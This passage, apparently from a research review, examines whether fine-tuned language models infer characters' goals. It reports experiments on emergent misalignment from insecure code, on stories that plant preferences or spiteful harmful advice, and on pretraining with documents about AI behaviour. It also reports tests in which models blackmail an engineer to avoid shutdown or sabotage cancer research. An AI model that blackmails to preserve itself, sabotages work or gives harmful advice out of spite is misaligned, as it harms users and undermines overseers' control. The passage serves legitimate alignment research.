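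Their best evidence against copying comes from models trained on insecure code. Fine-tuning a model to slip security flaws into its code makes it say, in unrelated conversations, that it wants to harm people. This hostility doesn't appear if the user's request in the training examples asks for insecure code, although the code is essentially the same. We can't infer a writer's motives from bad code written on request, just as we can't infer what Mara wants to drink from her walking past a closed café. A model that only copied the code would behave the same way in both cases.

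### Helpers who dislike spreadsheets

*Story Imprinting* (2026) uses stories in which one invented character helps another with a task and the narration hints at how the helper feels. For example, Mai reaches for the keyboard before she has looked away from the man asking for help, while Reese stops mid-keystroke when someone asks about a spreadsheet. Neither says whether they like the work, and both give good advice.

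The researchers fine-tuned Kimi-K2.6 (2026) on 4,000 such stories at a time, each with new names and settings. They then asked the model, as an ordinary assistant, to choose between two tasks. In one test, the choice was between a spreadsheet task and comforting somebody, the two tasks in the stories. In the other, it was between a logic puzzle and a request for something soothing to read or watch, neither of which had appeared in training. The table shows how often the model chose the spreadsheet or the puzzle.

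| Stories in the training text | Spreadsheet over comforting | Logic puzzle over soothing media |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36% | 38% |
| Helper's feelings not hinted at | 43% | 36% |
| Helper seems to like spreadsheets and dislike comforting | 66% | 61% |
| Helper seems to dislike spreadsheets and like comforting | 16% | 32% |

The model can't have recalled these characters, because a program had just invented them. It also can't have copied a stated preference, because the researchers removed stories that contained one. It picked up a preference from indirect signs and applied it to a new choice, which comes closer to inferring a goal than anything in the Pangolin experiments.

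A simpler possible explanation is that repeatedly seeing the word "spreadsheet" in gloomy sentences makes the model less likely to choose anything to do with spreadsheets, without it representing anybody's preference. The results for logic puzzles don't rule this out, because puzzles and spreadsheets are related topics. A better test would use stories in which the person asking for help hates spreadsheets and the helper loves them, since the sentences would be just as gloomy but would describe the other character's feelings.

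Another experiment in *Story Imprinting* suggests that models learn which character has which trait. Half of the 8,000 stories had a helpful character and the other half a dismissive one. When told not to do something, the helpful character started talking about bees and the dismissive one about crows, or the other way round in a second version. After fine-tuning, the assistant showed the helpful character's quirk in about 50% of conversations and the dismissive character's in about 10%. When the researchers instructed the model to be dismissive, the dismissive character's quirk became more common than the helpful character's. A model that had only learned to mention a particular animal after "don't" would not be expected to switch.

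The quirk is arbitrary, so this is evidence about traits, not goals. In a third experiment, the helper in the stories gives subtly harmful advice after an insult. GPT-4.1 (2025) was fine-tuned on 6,000 stories, 100 of which included such a scene. It then gave harmful advice in 16% of conversations in which the user became rude and in none in which the user stayed polite. The harmful advice was on topics such as cooking and home safety, which the stories had not covered in the same way. Spite would explain this pattern, but so would a learned rule that insults lead to bad advice.

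### Documents about how AI systems behave

In several 2026 studies, researchers trained models on text describing AI systems, then measured how the models behaved as AI systems themselves. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch. For some models, about 1% of the training text was invented articles, stories and lectures in which an AI faces a dilemma and either behaves well or doesn't. Each test question described a dilemma with two possible actions, one acceptable and one that served the AI at people's expense. The table shows how often the models chose the self-serving action before any post-training.

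| Training text | Questions that resembled the documents | Questions with no matching documents |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Web text with most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary text and documents about AIs behaving badly | 51% | 40% |
| Ordinary text and documents about AIs behaving well | 9% | 6% |

Only the second column of figures tests new situations, because the training data included thousands of documents about dilemmas similar to each question in the first. The effect of training on documents about good behaviour carried over to the new questions, but the effect of documents about bad behaviour didn't. Guessing would give 50%, so the models trained on ordinary text gave only weak predictions of what an AI would do. Those trained on documents about good behaviour gave strong predictions, but they may have learned just to choose whichever option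 sounds more conscientious.

If so, the effect should weaken when the test doesn't list the options. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026) reports a result of this kind. The researchers gave the same documents to a model the size of o4-mini, then trained it with reinforcement learning on mathematics and coding. The expected differences appeared on the multiple-choice questions but were smaller. In most open-conversation tests, the model that had read about good AIs did about as well as the one that had read about bad ones. On tasks in which the model acts on its own, neither differed significantly from a model that had read no such documents.

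Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues at Anthropic had more success in *Teaching Claude Why* (2026). They trained a Claude model on documents about the character Anthropic wants Claude to have and on stories about AIs that behave admirably. In a test where the model could blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down, the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, even though the stories were not about blackmail. The improvement persisted through reinforcement learning.

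OpenAI's and Anthropic's results conflict less than they seem to. On OpenAI's blackmail test, the model trained on documents about good AIs also behaved better than the one trained on documents about bad AIs. The amount of text probably doesn't explain the rest of the difference, since Kutasov and colleagues got a significant improvement from 14 million tokens of stories and OpenAI used about 340 million tokens of documents. The content may matter more, because OpenAI's documents showed many unrelated AIs choosing an action, while Anthropic's described one character in detail, including its values.

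A comparison by Kutasov and colleagues gives similar evidence, though it uses example conversations instead of descriptions. Training Claude Sonnet 4 (2025) on conversations in which the assistant resists a temptation reduced its rate of misbehaviour in similar tests only from 22% to 15%. When the assistant in the training examples also explained its reasons, the rate fell to about 3%. The same action can have many motives, so a reader who also learns the reason can better predict what the character will do next.

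### Predicting what Pangolin does and doing it

Predicting an action is different from performing it. A reader of *The Godfather* can predict, without hurting anyone, that Michael Corleone will take revenge. People can easily tell predicting from acting because a prediction is only a statement about what someone will do.

Whether a language model predicts how the chatbot Pangolin would reply or answers as Pangolin, it produces text, and a good prediction of a reply in German has the same words as the reply itself. Berglund and colleagues tested both kinds of prompt. Their largest GPT-3 scored 34% when prompted to say how Pangolin would respond to a user and 42% when prompted with "You are Pangolin". The second prompt had the advantage of matching the format of the example replies from the other chatbots, and it also let the model write down its instruction before answering. The smaller models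 scored similarly with both prompts, so there is little sign that the models treated the tasks differently.

The blur matters when a program carries out what the model writes. If a model connected to a mail account predicts that a fictional AI will send a threatening email, writing that prediction can cause a real one to be sent. Kutasov and colleagues think the model in their tests read the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and continued it as such stories usually go. In a test where the AI could sabotage cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved considerably more often when the AI in the prompt had a name other than Claude. We would expect this if the model was partly predicting what some other AI would do.

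Training a model on one agent can also change how it behaves as another. The assistant picked up Reese's dislike of spreadsheets, although no story said that the assistant was like Reese. Marks and colleagues' explanation, that training shows the model what sort of character the assistant is, doesn't obviously cover stories in which the assistant never appears. *Story Imprinting* suggests that the model matches situations that it represents similarly, so that a helpful person in a story and a helpful assistant in a chat trigger the same response. Similarly, in Kutasov and colleagues' experiments, teaching Claude Sonnet 4 to advise users on ethical dilemmas reduced its own misbehaviour in such dilemmas to about 1%.

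*Social Priors* (2026) reports that fine-tuning on descriptions of AI users changes how models trust and cooperate. If a model becomes more cautious with an agent it has read about, it is responding to that agent rather than imitating it, which requires some expectation of what the agent will do.

How a model plays a character is therefore an unreliable measure of whether it has inferred the character's goals. A post-trained model may be able to predict how far Michael Corleone would go and still write something milder when told to play him, as the models in the ANIMASK experiments tended to do. Conversely, an assistant that avoids spreadsheets may have absorbed a bias without being able to say that Reese dislikes them. Asking the fine-tuned model in the third person what Reese would choose, and comparing the answer with the model's own choices, would show which had happened. Anthropic's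 *persona selection model* leaves open whether post-training gives a model goals of its own beyond producing plausible text. If it does, the model's choices would reflect those goals as well as what it has learned about the characters it describes.
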